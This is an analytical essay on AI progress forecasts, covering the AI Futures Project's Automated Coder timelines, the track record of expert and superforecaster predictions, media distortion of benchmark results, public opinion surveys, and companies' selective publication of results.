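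AGI has already arrived if it is defined loosely enough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on an October 2026 survey by the publication Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Of 103 researchers, 22.3% (23 people) thought AGI existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Even if the 103 had been a random sample of researchers, the 95% interval for the first figure would run from about 15% to 31%.

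### From trend lines to dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive. This is its name for an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group first estimated the date by extending the trend in METR's time horizon, and now also uses coding uplift (how much faster AI makes a company's engineers) and revenue.

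Nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs, which is the weakness of this measure. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 12 hours. Reaching a month of work, or 160 hours, takes 3.7 doublings, and reaching a year, or 2,000 hours, takes 7.4. If each doubling takes four months, the month-long horizon is 15 months away and the year-long one is 30. If each takes seven months, they are 26 and 52 months away. The forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will keep getting faster, which can change the date even more.

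For uplift, the group assumes that the gain above normal speed grows exponentially. If AI now multiplies engineers' speed by u, the Automated Coder corresponds to a factor of U, and u − 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) months.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts the current factor at 2, the target at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months, so the wait is 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. The next table keeps his target and varies the other two numbers.

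| Current speed with AI | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times normal | 31 months | 44 months |
| 2 times | 15 months | 21 months |
| 4 times | 9 months | 13 months |

All these values have some support. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, because METR thinks that people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. The factor of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's employees. About seven months earlier the figure was 1.25, and after an adjustment for an unusually strong new model, this rise gives the doubling time of 3.5 months. But part of the apparent growth could come from comparing different groups and different averages, since the 1.25 was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4 was a geometric mean.

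The revenue method extrapolates from a historical pattern in which the leading AI company's annualized revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. Revenue is easy to count, but it depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to customers, as well as on AI capabilities.

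All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people guessed the key values for all three and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Eli Lifland had already seen results from the simple uplift formula when he chose his values. The forecasts also assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible, so a long pause in training would delay the Automated Coder without proving the forecasts wrong.

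New horizon data can change these forecasts substantially. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group wrote that a clearly faster-than-exponential METR trend would make its timelines much shorter. In practice the changes have been smaller. After the press misread an update in January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their estimates had moved gradually. Their second-quarter update shortened the timelines only slightly. By then METR had warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the evidence that could change the forecasts most had become hard to obtain.

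### How earlier forecasts turned out

Mathematics has produced some of the largest surprises. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025, and the experts in the field gave it 8.6% (FRI, 2025).

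The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey were no more accurate. They expected AI to be able to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 22 years, and to solve long-standing open problems such as a Millennium Prize Problem in 27. The unit distance result of May 2026, which disproved an 80-year-old conjecture, comes close to meeting both descriptions, about 19 years ahead of the first forecast and 24 years ahead of the second.

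*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 FRI's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 appears to qualify, although the Clay Institute hasn't decided on the prize. This early success doesn't contradict the forecast, but if the experts thought a solution equally likely in every year, they gave it only about a 7% chance of coming by then.

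FRI's panel also forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Eighteen days later METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours, so most of the increase the panel expected by the end of the year had appeared by early May.

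Its longer-term forecast is harder to reconcile with the shorter-term one. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. Some panelists may have expected a slowdown, or doubted that METR could measure a horizon that long.

Other forecasters expected too much. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress has been roughly 70% to 90% as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario, though the group was assessing its own forecast and the result depends on which measures it includes. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks some of the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had resolved by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold came true. The four that failed included predictions that radiologists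 would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't establish a general pattern, but they are consistent with the difference between benchmarks and ordinary jobs. AI can succeed at a contest once one system gets the answers right, but replacing radiologists requires AI that is reliable across many tasks and hospitals that are willing to use it.

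These records don't show whether studying trend lines makes people better forecasters. The experts in FRI's tournament thought Olympiad gold was nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but both groups thought it very unlikely, and they differed in much more than their knowledge of trends. *AI 2027* overestimated progress by less than AI Impacts' survey underestimated it in mathematics, but the two forecast different events. A fair test would be to show past scores to a random half of a group, ask everyone the same forecasting questions, and compare the two halves' accuracy once the outcomes are known.

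### From a result to a headline

Headlines usually report an AI result without explaining how it was measured. In 2018, AI systems passed the human score on SQuAD by selecting stretches of Wikipedia text that matched the reference answers more often than people paid $9 an hour did. A headline such as "AI reads better than people" leaves out what kind of text was used, how answers were matched and who the people were.

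METR's chart is especially easy to misread because its unit is ordinary working time. The Decoder's headline *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* includes the important qualifier "some". Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* has no such qualifier, so a reader could think a manager can hand an AI all her work for the week. But METR's tasks are mostly self-contained pieces of software work, and its usual standard is success half the time.

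Headlines differed over who had solved the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI credited "an Anthropic mathematician", Techno-Science credited "an AI", and International Business Times reported a "Claude-assisted proof". The last is closest to Alpöge's account of working with Claude. Someone who read only one of the other two would get a different idea of what AI can do alone.

Surveys of researchers go through the same process. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, its first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* put the earlier of the 2023 survey's two 50% dates in its headline. For occupations, it gives the 10% date, 2037, but omits the 50% date, 2116. When a journal published the survey, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* described it as released "this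 month", although the answers dated from October 2023. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* is presented as giving the year when AI will "take control". The article explains that the survey doesn't predict this, and it gives both dates correctly.

Researchers can also leave caveats out of their own summaries. In February 2026 FRI published a blog post and a full report on when superforecasters expected AI to beat them on ForecastBench, FRI's forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the post omits nuance in the report, and rejects the description "bullish". Good Judgment has an interest here because its business relies on human superforecasters.

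Once a result is familiar, writers use it as evidence for other claims. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) mentions AI's answers to decades-old mathematical problems while explaining how AI could destroy humanity. A solved problem is reasonable evidence of growing ability, but the researchers' warnings in the article are about an AI's goals and whether people can control it, which a solved problem doesn't show.

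### What the public expects

The American public in FRI's panel expects slower progress than the experts do. This group has about 1,400 people, mostly keen participants in earlier studies, and FRI weights them to match the national population. Their forecast for METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was three hours, close to the experts' 3.4. But they didn't expect it to reach eight hours until 2037. Those forecasts imply one doubling in about eight months, then fewer than one and a half doublings in the next ten years. Many probably had no trend in mind when they answered.

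Their view of AI's importance barely changed either. FRI twice asked where AI's impact by 2040 would fall on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
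| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Benchmark scores rose quickly in those nine months, so rising scores alone evidently don't change most people's expectations by much. The second survey ended on 11 May 2026, before OpenAI's large mathematical releases and the Riemann proof, so it can't show how people reacted to them. The AI Futures Project's largest error in *AI 2027* was its forecast of how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, since the survey it used as a measure showed no increase. The group still thinks AI has become more prominent, and wonders whether it picked the wrong survey question.

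The results of polls about AI's effects depend heavily on the sample and wording. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. In FRI's panel, the figures were 42% of the public and 57.5% of experts. The expert figures are close, but the public figures differ by 25 points. American opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a year. FRI's keen volunteers may like technology more than most people do.

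Fear of AI was also common before the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, in which 53% thought AI at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity and 63% thought it likely to escape human control. The breakthroughs can't have caused these earlier fears, though they may have strengthened them since.

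These polls recorded opinions without varying what people knew about AI's results, so none of them shows that a benchmark, a chart or a solved problem changed anyone's mind. Researchers could test this with a survey experiment that describes the same scores differently to randomly assigned groups. They could tell one group that the AI beats the average person, another that it trails a panel of people, and a third that it has solved no open problem. If the groups then gave different dates for human-level AI, the choice of measure would explain the difference.

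Such expectations can affect young mathematicians' choice of career. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed graduate students and postdocs about AI's effect on their research, the job market and the future of the field. The debate had been full of Fields medallists, AI companies and established professors, and they wanted to give a platform to the people with the most at stake. The survey captures opinion at one moment, so it can't separate the effect of the year's announcements from worries people already had.

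### What companies choose to publish

AI companies run many more tests than they publicise, so a company can mislead people without reporting any false scores. Suppose two companies have equally good models and test both on the same 20 benchmarks. By luck, each model comes first on ten. If each company publishes only the ten where its own model came first, both can truthfully claim to lead on every benchmark in their announcement.

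Developers can also shape expectations through their choice of comparison. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra quoted the finding that the model beat the human reference on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. That figure does not reflect the model's score of 62.7% with the standard harness.

Solved problems make even better publicity. Few people know whether ten more points on a benchmark is a lot, but most people understand that mathematicians failed to solve a problem for 80 years. OpenAI announced Astra's ten mathematical results a month before it released the model, and the October manuscripts came from a model that nobody outside the company could use. Days after the unit distance result, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had found a similar disproof. Companies competing for customers and investors have good reason to report a famous success at once and little reason to report failed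 attempts. Still, researchers announce discoveries for many reasons, so these examples don't prove that the companies chose the problems for marketing.

Companies sometimes publish figures that make their products look weaker. OpenAI disclosed that its agents, working on their own, completed only 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours, far below what METR's tests would suggest. Anthropic let METR assess how quickly it was improving its models, but its redactions prevented outsiders from checking the conclusion.

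Such choices also affect forecasts by people who try hard to be independent. The AI Futures Project relies partly on Anthropic's surveys of its own employees, because few outsiders can observe how much AI speeds up work at an AI company. With a doubling time of five months, replacing the employees' factor of 4 with METR's low figure of 1.04 postpones the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by 31 months. Kokotajlo's factor of 2 is a compromise between company and outside evidence. If Anthropic stopped publishing its surveys, he would have much less evidence for that guess.
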